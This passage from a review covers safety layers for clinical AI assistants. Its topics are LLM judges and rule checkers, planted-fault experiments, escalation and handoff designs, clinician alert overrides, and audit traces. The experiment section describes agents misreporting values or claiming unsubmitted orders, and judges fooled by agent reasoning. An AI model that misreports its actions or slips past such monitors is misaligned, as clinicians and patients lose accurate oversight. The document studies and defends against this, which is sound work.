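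Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking each one against the note worked better. A version that used separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A version that used a single call detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed well over half of the notes with omissions. They also failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

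This preprint may understate what current judges can do, because the eight designs ran with no reasoning effort. When the model had room to reason, one prompt's score on omissions rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. However, the benchmark was built in a way that resembles the winning method, which could have favored it. Fox and colleagues answer this objection partly with a blinded review by a physician, who sided with the step-by-step version on all ten disputed notes but was also one of the paper's authors.

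A rule layer already specifies which facts matter, so the judge can answer closed questions instead of listing everything in the record. One such question is "Does any note describe the patient slipping, falling or being found on the floor?" Code can then compare the judge's answers with the extractor's. This makes the judge a second extractor with a different prompt, and it will share many of the first one's errors if it is the same model.

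### Asking someone

Asking about falls is the only one of these checks that can find a fall nobody recorded. It is also the slowest, although a single question takes far less time than a full history. In *Evaluating the quality, feasibility and patient satisfaction of medication history taking*, a telephone interview about all of a patient's medicines took 15.7 minutes on average.

People also give incomplete answers, and staff record them incompletely. *Medications and patient safety in the trauma setting* (DeAntonio, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reviews four studies of injured patients. One compared what ambulance and hospital staff recorded for 2,110 people aged 55 or over with head injuries. Hospital staff identified 28% as taking an anticoagulant or antiplatelet drug, and ambulance staff 16%. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for warfarin but only 0.45 for newer anticoagulants such as apixaban.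 In another of the studies, 48.8% of patients had at least one error in their hospital medication orders, even though all were awake and able to describe their medicines. Most of the errors were omissions.

So the clinic should check the drug list for an anticoagulant and ask the patient about it only as a backup, but it should ask the patient directly about the fall. If the nurse's notes record a fall, a "no" from the patient should not override that record.

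Clinicians miss omissions too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions and wrong statements at similar rates.

### An experiment with planted faults

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on combining rules with model judges. The experiment used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record in which a language-model agent looks up data and submits orders. Ghafouri had two agents attempt 315 tasks and kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. He then added scripted runs to fill the gaps, mainly for drug orders, for a total of 193 correct runs.

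Ghafouri then copied these runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as a tenfold dose or an order for the wrong patient, producing 416 faulty runs with eight types of fault. Six openly available models judged the correct and faulty runs separately, so a model would gain nothing by flagging every run. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, to test whether the models were reacting to the editing itself.

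The table shows the share of faults that each method detected. The judges saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data returned by the record.

| Planted fault | Faulty runs | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
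| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The skipped laboratory check is the fault most like a missed trigger. Ghafouri deleted the step in which the agent looked up a result before ordering treatment, but left the order and the final answer unchanged. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 of these runs because it checks answers and orders, which were still correct. The rule checker caught all 38 because it also receives the list of steps.

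The rule checker and the majority of judges together detected 97% of the faults. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 4% of faults (29% × 13%), so together they would detect about 96%, close to the observed figure. Every fault they both missed must have been a misreported value, because for each of the other types in the table, at least one of the two caught everything.

The judges were much less independent of one another. Ghafouri scored them by how much more often they flagged a faulty run than its correct original. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six combined scored about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same faults. Adding the rule checker to the judges therefore helped more than adding more judges to the first one.

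The information given to the judges mattered even more. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from faulty runs with the same answer. Adding the agent's actions helped, and adding the data returned by the record helped further. Adding the agent's reasoning, however, made them worse at noticing misreported values. Of 40 reviewed verdicts that wrongly passed a run, nine included an explanation that stated that the reported value contradicted the record. For the constructed patient, a judge should therefore receive the nurse's note and the extracted facts, but not the extractor's explanation of why the slip didn't matter.

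The 97% does not measure how many false alarms the combination would raise in a clinic. All the correct runs had passed the rule checker by design, so the checker's false alarms could not appear in the results. For the strongest judge alone, Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were faulty.

The checker also had access to the full coded record, so its 71% applies to rules running on good facts. A fall recorded in free text would be harder to catch. The tasks were short, each faulty run had a single fault, and the judges were open models that may be weaker than the best current ones.

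### Testing from the raw text

An end-to-end test starts with the raw notes, the drug list and the patient's message instead of facts already known to be correct, runs the whole system, and scores what the patient would receive. For the constructed patient, the test passes only if the paracetamol reply does not go out and the advice to attend hospital reaches a clinician.

Each test case needs a counterpart that differs in one fact. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), whose method Ghafouri adapted, a judge was given only a customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34–76% of runs with faults that had left the reply unchanged, although it could not have detected those faults. It flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like moderate success.

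A team can make a family of cases from one sentence by moving, renaming or negating the trigger:

| Version of the nurse's note | Recent fall? | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Pt slipped in bathroom Sun pm" | Yes | A basic extraction failure |
| The same sentence, at the end of a long physiotherapy letter | Yes | The system doesn't retrieve the letter, or the model loses the line |
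| "Found on bathroom floor Sun pm" | Yes | The definition of a fall is too narrow |
| "Pt did not slip or fall" | No | The model or the text search ignores negation |
| "Daughter slipped in bathroom Sun pm" | No | The system confuses the patient with a relative |
| "Pt slipped in bathroom 3 weeks ago" | No | The date calculation is wrong |
| No mention of a slip or fall | Not documented | The extractor invents facts or treats silence as "no" |

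The last version is harder to make than it looks, because a note can reveal the same fact in more than one place. If a tester deletes "slipped in bathroom" but leaves "landed on L side, bruised hip", a careful reader would still suspect a fall. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in consultation notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

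A test's correct answers should come from the full record, not from a summary of it. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A team that used such notes as its answer key would mark an extractor wrong for correctly reporting a fact the note left out.

*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) offers a useful format for recording the cases. Each of its 44 synthetic cases has a prompt, an unsafe answer, a clinician's description of what went wrong and a severity score. Most also have a label for the safety boundary that failed. The most common label is a missed urgent escalation, with 16 cases. Only one clinician has reviewed the cases and the preprint reports no model results, so a clinic could use the format but would need its own cases.

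Teams should then report results for each rule. Ghafouri's checker detected 71% of all faults, but it caught every wrong-patient fault and no wrong-code faults. A team that read only the total might try to improve the whole checker, when the largest gap was a single missing rule about codes.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a rule is tested on 300 independent patients for whom it should fire, and the system misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% miss rate would therefore have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing this test. At 95% confidence, the result excludes only miss rates above about 1%.

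With no misses, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. To get it down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 eligible cases without a miss. With one miss in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Testing for missed triggers requires messages from eligible patients, meaning those for whom the rule should fire. If these make up 2% of messages, a random sample needs about 15,000 messages to contain 300 of them. Searching the notes for words such as "fall" would find them faster, but it would leave out cases with unusual wording, and the system would score well on the cases that remained.

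The cases also have to be independent. The seven versions of the nurse's note help locate a fault, but they all come from one patient, so they can't count as seven of the 300 cases. For the same reason, Fox and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole consultations instead of single notes.

Labeling 300 cases for each of forty rules would mean labeling 12,000 cases, which few clinics could do. It makes sense to concentrate on the rules where a miss could kill someone and accept wider uncertainty for the rest. A test that starts from the record also can't count falls that nobody recorded. To estimate those, the clinic would have to phone a random sample of patients and ask whether they had fallen.

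### Emergency routing at Hinge Health

AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026) summarizes a conference talk by Rashi Agrawal, who leads AI work at Hinge Health, an online exercise therapy company. In the company's design, every message from a member first passes through a layer of code. If the member mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an acute medical emergency, the code directs them to 911 or 988, and the conversational model never receives the message. Most other messages go on to the model, which cannot overrule an escalation.

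This order has an advantage over checking a draft afterwards, because a badly written or manipulated reply cannot interfere with the escalation. But the code still has to recognise the emergency. According to the write-up, the talk does not explain how the system does this reliably. Agrawal gives no detection rate or test results. The constructed patient asks only what to take for a headache, so the design would help only if the code layer connected the headache with apixaban and the fall.

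Agrawal also recommends monitoring live conversations with automated judges, members' ratings and human review. Reviewers should read a random sample of conversations and every high-stakes case. Reading the high-stakes cases is a good way to find false alarms and bad handling, but an unrecognised emergency may not be among them. The random sample could include it, though probably not soon. If one message in 10,000 contains a missed emergency, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none.

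## Acting when a rule fires and when a clinician disagrees

When a rule fires, the clinic still has to decide what the patient receives. For the constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache), it could do five things with the paracetamol draft:

| Action | Result for the constructed patient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | The reply goes out with an extra line about going to hospital | The reply contradicts itself |
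| Repair and recheck | The model rewrites the draft, and the validator runs again | The new draft can satisfy the rule and still be poor advice |
| Replace | The patient gets fixed text that clinicians wrote in advance | The text can't allow for anything unusual about the patient |
| Block | The patient gets nothing | Someone who may be bleeding waits for an answer |
| Hand off | A clinician gets the draft and the rule that fired | It works only if the clinician reads it in time |

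The right choice depends mainly on whether a clinician can respond before the harm occurs and whether one text would suit everyone who triggers the rule. For the ibuprofen rule, adding a warning is enough because it is consistent with the rest of the reply. When the head-injury rule fires on a weekday morning, the system should hand the case to a clinician. At two in the morning, with nobody on duty, it should put the case on the morning list and send fixed text telling the patient to go to an emergency department. If the right answer varies between patients, as with a question about a dose, the overnight text can give the number of a staffed telephone line.

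Blocking works better for orders than for messages to patients. When a rule blocks a drug order, the doctor sees this on the screen, but a patient whose reply never arrives may assume nothing is wrong.

### A supervisor with and without handoff

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a preprint of August 2026 from Duke University, compares several of these actions. In this design, the model writes a reply and fills in a "safety card" stating, among other things, what kind of action the reply takes, how confident the model is and what information is missing. Code then runs 15 checks, nearly all of them in five gates:

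- The schema gate checks that the card is complete and readable.
- The authority gate checks that the reply stays within its permitted role, for example by not giving patients a diagnosis.
- The completeness gate looks for replies that go ahead despite missing, contradictory or outdated information.
- The tool gate checks that the model opened the right patient's record and has evidence for its recommendations.
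- The metamorphic gate compares replies to altered versions of a case. For example, removing information should not make the advice more specific.

The verdicts are pass, revise, block and escalate. After a "revise" verdict, the model gets up to two attempts to repair its reply, and the case escalates if violations remain. Only a patient identity mismatch leads to an immediate block.

The Duke team tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios. One set was synthetic and covered eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and drug errors. The other came from a research database of hospital records. With handoff on, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated reply. With handoff off, the team scored the original reply as though the user had received it. No clinician reviewed the withheld replies in either condition, so the experiment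 measures what the layer withholds, not how well a handoff works.

The "deploy" violation rate is the share of scenarios in which the user receives a reply that breaks a check. The "strict" rate also counts replies that the layer withheld. For Qwen 7B with repair, the deploy rate on the synthetic set was 3.0% and the strict rate 79.5%. Few bad replies reached users, mainly because the layer withheld 157 of the 200 replies.

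The table gives the results on the synthetic set with ordinary repair:

| Model | Violations without the layer | Delivered, handoff on | Delivered, handoff off | Replies that pass | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% | 95.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 88.5% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
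| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 87.5% |

The abstract reports deploy rates of at most 6% with handoff across all the models, and the highest in the tables is 4.0%. For rates without handoff, it gives a range of 0 to 50%, which fits the recommended setup, where extra prompts guide the model back to the required format. With ordinary repair or simple blocking, Qwen's rate reached about 80%.

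At the same rates, clinicians at a clinic with 500 drafts a day would have to deal with about 390 of them if it used Qwen and two or three if it used Sonnet.

The Duke team conclude that repair success predicts how safe a model is without handoff. Qwen fits this explanation, because it often produced a malformed card and the repair step needs a valid one. Llama 8B does not fit, because 21 of its 22 attempted repairs succeeded, yet 34.5% of its replies still broke a check with handoff off. The layer had blocked 69 of its 200 replies without attempting a repair, which happens only when there is an identity mismatch. A useful repair rate would also count these blocked replies.

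The extra format prompts also helped less consistently across models than the recommendation suggests. They raised Qwen's share of passing replies from 21.5% to 51.5% but lowered Meditron's from 88.5% to 81.0%.

A larger test used Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios from three American hospitals. Without the layer, 24.9% of replies broke a check. With repair and handoff, the deploy rate was 0.0% and 98.0% of replies passed. With handoff turned off, the deploy rate was 2.4% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 3.0%). The scenarios came from only 645 patient encounters, four to five per encounter, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

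### Why a low violation rate is not clinical adequacy

These violations breach the layer's own checks. With handoff on, the layer withholds most replies that fail those checks, so a low deploy rate is almost guaranteed. A program that answered every question with "Please consult your healthcare provider" would have a deploy rate of 0%. Llama 8B came fairly close to this on HealthBench Hard, the set of difficult health conversations. Its deploy rate was 0.0%, but only 9.8% of its replies passed.

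The Duke team also asked one emergency physician, who did not see the verdicts, to rate 50 outputs from the three-hospital test. The physician rated 5 of the 30 passed replies as potentially harmful, including 2 with catastrophic severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, an unsuitable drug and a missed acute neurological problem, the same kind of error as the paracetamol reply.

The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as potentially harmful but found critical information missing from all of them. The physician saw only the fixed message that had replaced each reply, so these ratings cannot show whether the layer was right to intervene. The message could still do harm in practice, because the constructed patient may read "Please consult your healthcare provider" on a Friday evening and wait until Monday to seek care.

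The physician judged five of the 30 replies potentially harmful, or 16.7% (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 33.6%). If the 30 are representative, about 480 of the 2,876 passed replies in the larger test were potentially harmful, and even the lower limit would mean about 210. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on one physician's opinion of a small sample, but the gap between it and the deploy rate of 0.0% is too large to ignore.

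Much of the gap comes from the safety card, which the model fills in and many of the checks depend on. A model that fails to classify a headache after a fall as dangerous can enter high confidence and no missing information. None of the 15 checks compares the advice with a guideline on head injuries, so the paracetamol reply could pass all five gates. A clinic should therefore have clinicians rate a sample of passed replies and report the result beside the violation rate.

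### How often clinicians override alerts

Whether a handoff works also depends on how the clinician responds. Most of the evidence comes from drug alerts in ordinary prescribing systems, and clinicians override most of these alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint covering 44 studies, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) estimate an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts.

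Labeling an alert as severe doesn't stop doctors from overriding it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. The most common alert concerned a factor Xa inhibitor, the class of drug that includes apixaban, combined with another anticoagulant. Doctors overrode it 92.4% of the time. Some of these doctors were probably switching a patient from one drug to the other, which can look like a dangerous combination in the record.

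Many overrides are appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary-care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. But across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the proportion ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Clinicians may also override an alert because they plan to address the problem later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 59.6% of 1,243 cases. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient.

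Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers seldom measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to recognise alert fatigue and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately and treating a lasting fall from an earlier baseline as fatigue. A clinic could measure this share by having a second clinician judge a sample of responses to each rule every month.

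Clinicians may override alerts less often when the alerts use more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. The rate was 60% if the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% otherwise, so clinicians may have taken earlier use as a sign that the drug was safe for that patient. If they were right, the rule needs an exclusion for earlier use; if not, the alert should explain why earlier use is not reassuring.

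Alerts can be useful even when clinicians often override them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, though most studies were of weak quality and only 8 of the 13 randomised trials showed a benefit. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's health-research agency, AHRQ, rates the evidence that decision support reduces medication errors as moderate and the evidence that it reduces harm from drugs as low.

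### Prescription review at a Shanghai hospital

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, report on a rule system in daily use at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. It contains no language model. In 2024 it checked about 2.56 million prescriptions and flagged 123,914 of them, at three levels:

| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged | Not issued |
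|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The levels covered different problems, and the hospital had downgraded some kinds of alert to reminders, so the table exaggerates the effect of the level itself. Still, a reminder that stops 1% of prescriptions is barely worth showing. Requiring a reason gives the doctor a moment to reconsider, but about 97% of prescriptions went ahead once doctors had entered a reason.

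Pharmacists could review warnings when they were online, but they received only 1,384 cases in the year, about four a day. If a pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription, so the handoff failed open. Reviews timed out in 295 cases. Pharmacists objected to 220 prescriptions, and doctors rejected 60 of those objections. A 30-second limit may be reasonable for eye drops with a patient waiting at the desk. For the head-injury rule, the system should send the emergency text if no one answers in time.

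The most instructive case was mometasone nasal spray. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril. The prescribing software entered "2" by default, meaning two sprays per nostril, but the rule system interpreted it as the total for both nostrils. The overdose therefore matched the correct dose, and the system flagged only two to four such prescriptions a month. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, it flagged 3,022 in May.

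The effect was the same as with a missed trigger, although no language model was involved. Override statistics could not have revealed the failure, because doctors cannot override an alert that never appears. Tang and colleagues had no independent check of unflagged prescriptions, so other rules may also be failing to fire.

That drug accounted for 15,113 (37%) of the 40,877 prescriptions stopped during the year. Many of these alerts corrected a default value that the hospital's own software had filled in. Changing the default for children would probably have prevented many of the overdoses and spared doctors thousands of interruptions.

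The study did not measure whether harm to patients decreased. It counts a prescription as "irrational" when a rule flags it, so its reported improvement in prescribing has the same weakness as the Duke violation rates.

### A reviewer's daily load

The Shanghai hospital's volume is useful for estimating how much work a rule layer creates. It handled about 7,000 prescriptions a day. Suppose 70 of them really need changing and the rules find 63. The reviewers' load is then

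hours per day = problems found ÷ precision × minutes per review ÷ 60

where precision is the share of flags that are right. At two minutes per review, the load would be:

| Precision | Flags per day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 2.3 hours |
| 50% | 126 | 4.2 hours |
| 20% | 315 | 10.5 hours |
| 5% | 1,260 | 42 hours |

In all four rows, the rules catch the same 63 problems. A pharmacist with seven hours for reviews can handle 210 flags, so the rules need a precision of at least 30% for the pharmacist to review every flag. The hospital's system actually flagged about 339 prescriptions a day. Reviewing all of them would take more than 11 hours, so it isn't surprising that doctors dealt with nearly all of them alone.

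A more sensitive rule set can protect fewer patients. Suppose a second set finds all 70 problems at 5% precision, which means 1,400 flags a day. If tired reviewers act correctly on 60% of the real problems, they fix 42. With the first set, at 50% precision, reviewers who act correctly on 95% of the real problems it flags fix about 60. These percentages are invented, but a clinic can measure its own by adding a few known problems to the queue. The same calculation applies to fail-closed defaults, which produce more flags when facts are missing.

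### Letting clinicians override, and stopping them

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) define a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action completely or allows it only if a third party agrees. Whether a rule layer should have any hard stops is disputed, because having too few or too many can harm patients.

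The argument for letting clinicians override every rule is that the system can make mistakes, and a clinician who sees one should be able to act on it. The extractor may report a fall when the patient only stumbled onto a sofa, or the rule itself may be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-assessment alert for nurses that fired because of an old problem-list entry, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission.

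Hard stops can also delay necessary treatment. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The combination is dangerous, but the alternatives are worse for some patients. The trial ended early because some patients got a necessary antibiotic late or had their warfarin stopped by mistake.

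Clinicians who see many false alarms can start to override alerts without reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that this habit then carries over to correct alerts. Some errors, such as an order in the wrong patient's record, have no legitimate exception, so an override button serves no purpose for them.

Requiring a second person's agreement is a compromise whose effect depends on the rule. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist before prescribing certain drug pairs, and they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. When doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat a test, they did so for only 3% of the alerts, according to a study cited in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*. Doctors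 seldom need a duplicate test enough to phone for it, but a risky drug pair may be the best treatment available.

The better policy is to allow overrides by default and keep a short list of hard stops. A rule belongs on that list only if its facts come from reliable coded data, legitimate exceptions are very rare and the harm it prevents would be serious. Somebody must also be available to release the order quickly if the rule is wrong. Rules against ordering for the wrong patient and against tenfold overdoses are good candidates. Keeping the list short also helps clinicians accept it. TechTarget's summary of the review of hard stops mentions a study that linked good acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared.

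The head-injury rule doesn't qualify, because it depends on a fall that a model extracted from a note. But it can still be a hard stop for the assistant and clerical staff that a clinician can override. Front-desk staff then couldn't send the paracetamol reply with one click, but the duty clinician could release it after phoning the patient and giving a short reason.

If clinicians release nearly all of these drafts, the clinic should check the extracted facts before it weakens the rule.

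## Keeping records that let others check a decision

Checking the extracted facts is easy on the day a rule fires. Six months later, the nurse may have corrected the note, the clinic may have rewritten the rule and the supplier may have replaced the model. If the family of the constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days earlier and a new headache) then questions the advice, an auditor has to answer five questions from stored records:

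- What did the system know when it reached its verdict?
- Which rules did it consider?
- Why did one rule prevail over another?
- What did the system show, and to whom?
- What did the clinician do?

The decision trace has to hold the answers. For the constructed patient, a full one might look like this:

```
DECISION   48213, Tuesday 6 October 2026, 09:14

INPUTS     frozen at 09:14, fingerprint 7c1e...
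  drug list     apixaban 5 mg twice daily, active
  nurse, Mon    "Pt slipped in bathroom Sun pm, landed on L side,
                bruised hip. No dizziness beforehand. Daughter
                also had a fall last month."
  message       "I have a new headache. What can I take for it?"
  draft reply   "Take paracetamol. Call again if the headache
                lasts a week."
  searched      all notes since 29 September: 3 found, 3 read

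VERSIONS   drafting model D-5, prompt 12
           extractor E-3, prompt 17, schema 9
           rule set 31, validator 2.4

FACTS
  takes an anticoagulant        yes      code: drug list
  takes an antiplatelet         no       code: drug list
  reports pain                  yes      model: "new headache"
  date of fall                  4 Oct    model: "slipped in

bathroom Sun pm"
  fell in the past 7 days       yes      code: from the date
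  record says head not hit      no       model: 3 notes read
  assessed since the fall       no       model: 3 notes read
  care plan rules out hospital  no       code: no plan on file
  signs of a stroke             unknown  model: not mentioned

RULES THAT FIRED
  PAIN-1 v3     pain relief at home           pass
  IBU-1 v2      warn against ibuprofen        revise
  HEAD-1 v4     emergency department today    escalate

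RULES THAT DID NOT FIRE
  PLATELET-1 v2   takes an antiplatelet: no
  PLAN-1 v1       care plan rules out hospital: no
  STROKE-1 v5     signs of a stroke: unknown

OVERRIDE   HEAD-1 defeats PAIN-1
VERDICT    escalate

SHOWN      09:15, to Dr Lee: the draft, HEAD-1, IBU-1, the nurse's
           words, and "ask about signs of a stroke"
RESPONSE   09:32, Dr Lee: agreed with HEAD-1. Phoned the patient,
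           found no signs of a stroke, advised going to hospital
           today and avoiding ibuprofen.
```

The "shown" entry is separate because Dr Lee saw much less than the trace contains. If the screen had left out the nurse's words, Dr Lee would not have known about the slip, even though the system had recorded it.

### Rules that did not fire

Many systems log only the rules that fire. Suppose the extractor had missed the slip. Such a log would then contain one line for the constructed patient:

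```
PAIN-1, IBU-1    verdict: revise
```

The twin who never fell would get the same line, and so would anyone else on an anticoagulant who asked about pain. Nothing in the line suggests that a head-injury rule exists. The full trace would add:

```
HEAD-1 v4    did not fire    fell in the past 7 days: no
                             no words quoted; 3 notes read
```

This entry doesn't reveal the error either, because the false "no" looks like a true one. But it shows which fact kept the rule from firing, and an auditor can check that fact against the preserved copy of the nurse's note.

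The clinic can also search for such entries. Suppose that in 1,000 of 50,000 messages the fall was the only condition missing for HEAD-1, and that 20 of those patients had fallen, according to their notes. A reviewer who reads 300 of these 1,000 records, chosen at random, will find six missed falls on average and has less than a 0.1% chance of finding none. If the 300 are chosen at random from all 50,000 records, the chance of finding none is about 89%.

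The shorter list leaves out any patient for whom the system also lost another fact, such as one whose apixaban isn't on the drug list, so some purely random sampling is still necessary.

Records that let others check a decision depend on the validator evaluating every rule. ClinGuard, the layer that checks proposed actions against hospital policies, stops at the first group of checks that a proposal fails. Its record then has no results for the later groups, and an auditor can't tell what they would have been. Stopping early saves very little time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, with 32 simulated users at once, the checks took a median of 13 milliseconds and the language model 26.8 seconds.

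### Frozen inputs and replay

ClinGuard stores a hash of its frozen snapshot of the patient's data. A hash is a short value that a program computes from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the hash.

A hash can show that data have changed, but nobody can recover the old data from it. Wu and colleagues publish a sample record that identifies some of the patient's data by a search for the latest result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Anyone who repeated that search a month later could get a newer result. The clinic therefore has to keep the values as they were when the decision was made, under the same access controls as the rest of the patient's record.

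Replay means running the stored version of the rules on the stored facts and comparing the result with the stored verdict. A match proves that the system applied those rules to those facts, but not that the facts were right. If the extractor missed the slip, every replay will still return "revise" and match the record.

| Check | What it tests | If the extractor missed the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Run the stored rules on the stored facts | Whether the system applied the rules | Everything matches |
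| Run a different extractor on the frozen text | Whether another model or prompt reads the text differently | It may find the slip |
| Have a person read the frozen text | Whether the facts match the text | The person will probably find it |
| Search the patient's whole record | Whether the frozen text was complete | It can find a note the system never fetched |
| Ask the patient | Whether the record matches what happened | It can find even an unrecorded fall |

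Storing the extractor's answers is more reliable than running it again later. The answers can change between runs when random sampling is on, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' mental-health layer, and the supplier may withdraw the model.

The trace should also keep the model's judgements separate from the rule results. This separation let Lyu and colleagues identify the extraction prompt as the source of a jump in blocked replies. Any explanation a model writes for the clinician needs its own field, because even a fluent explanation may differ from the actual reason for the verdict, which is in the rule results.

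Auditors also need to know that nobody has edited the record. Each entry in ClinGuard's ledger contains the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. However, an administrator with full access could delete the newest entries, or replace both the ledger and the program that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require write-once storage, a read-only copy for oversight staff and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. They don't use a blockchain, because within a single hospital it would add cost without making the record more trustworthy.

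### Changing a rule

An auditor who reads "HEAD-1 v4" must be able to look up what version 4 required. This is much easier if the clinic stores its rules as data, separate from the program that runs them. In ClinGuard, each rule has a permanent identifier, a version number, a named owner, a list of approvers and a set of tests. The owner matters because guidelines change, and a rule nobody is responsible for can stay active for years after its source is withdrawn. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software can record this work but can't provide the people to do it.

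In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a 2026 workshop paper, Zheng, Chua and colleagues suggest that hospitals use community-maintained packages of guideline rules, each fixed to a version, and test every new version on past patients. They present this as a vision and have not built the system.

Before a ClinGuard rule can block anything, it has to pass three kinds of test. For HEAD-1, these might be:

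| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Must fire | The constructed patient |
| Must not fire | The twin who never fell |
| Must abstain | A patient whose notes did not load |

Each new version of a rule also runs on stored past decisions. Someone reviews every case it would newly block, and a named person must approve every case it would newly allow.

These replays work only if the stored facts are detailed enough. If the clinic wants to extend HEAD-1's window from 7 days to 14, old traces that contain only "fell in the past 7 days: no" won't show which patients fell ten days earlier. The trace above therefore stores the date of the fall, but replaying the longer window would also require the extractor to have read two weeks of notes.

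The new version can then run in shadow mode, processing live messages without affecting care. Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred cases for each task and hospital unit as a working minimum, but that is very few for a rare trigger. If 2% of messages should trigger the rule, 300 messages contain about six that should. Clinicians who didn't write the rules then judge a sample, weighted toward cases in which the system's confidence was near the cut-off. A confident "no" for the fall would not be near the cut-off, so the sample should also include cases in which rules did not fire.

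Each failure belongs in a permanent register, like the 31-entry one for the pharmacist pipeline. A useful entry gives the decision number, the fact that was lost, the step where it was lost, the repair and a test case that is run from then on. Closed entries should stay in the register because a new model or prompt can bring back an old failure. ClinGuard can draft an incident report when it vetoes or escalates a proposal, but it may do neither if it misses a trigger. Staff therefore need a way to open an entry themselves, for example when a hospital reports a brain bleed in someone who had received the paracetamol reply.

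### ClinGuard's controls and tests

Of ClinGuard's four verdicts, approve and veto correspond to pass and block, and the other two are revise and escalate. A proposed action goes through five gates, which check:

1. whether the assistant has permission to do this
2. whether each claim points to a source
3. whether the action meets the relevant policies
4. whether it is complete and consistent
5. how risky it is, and who has to sign it off

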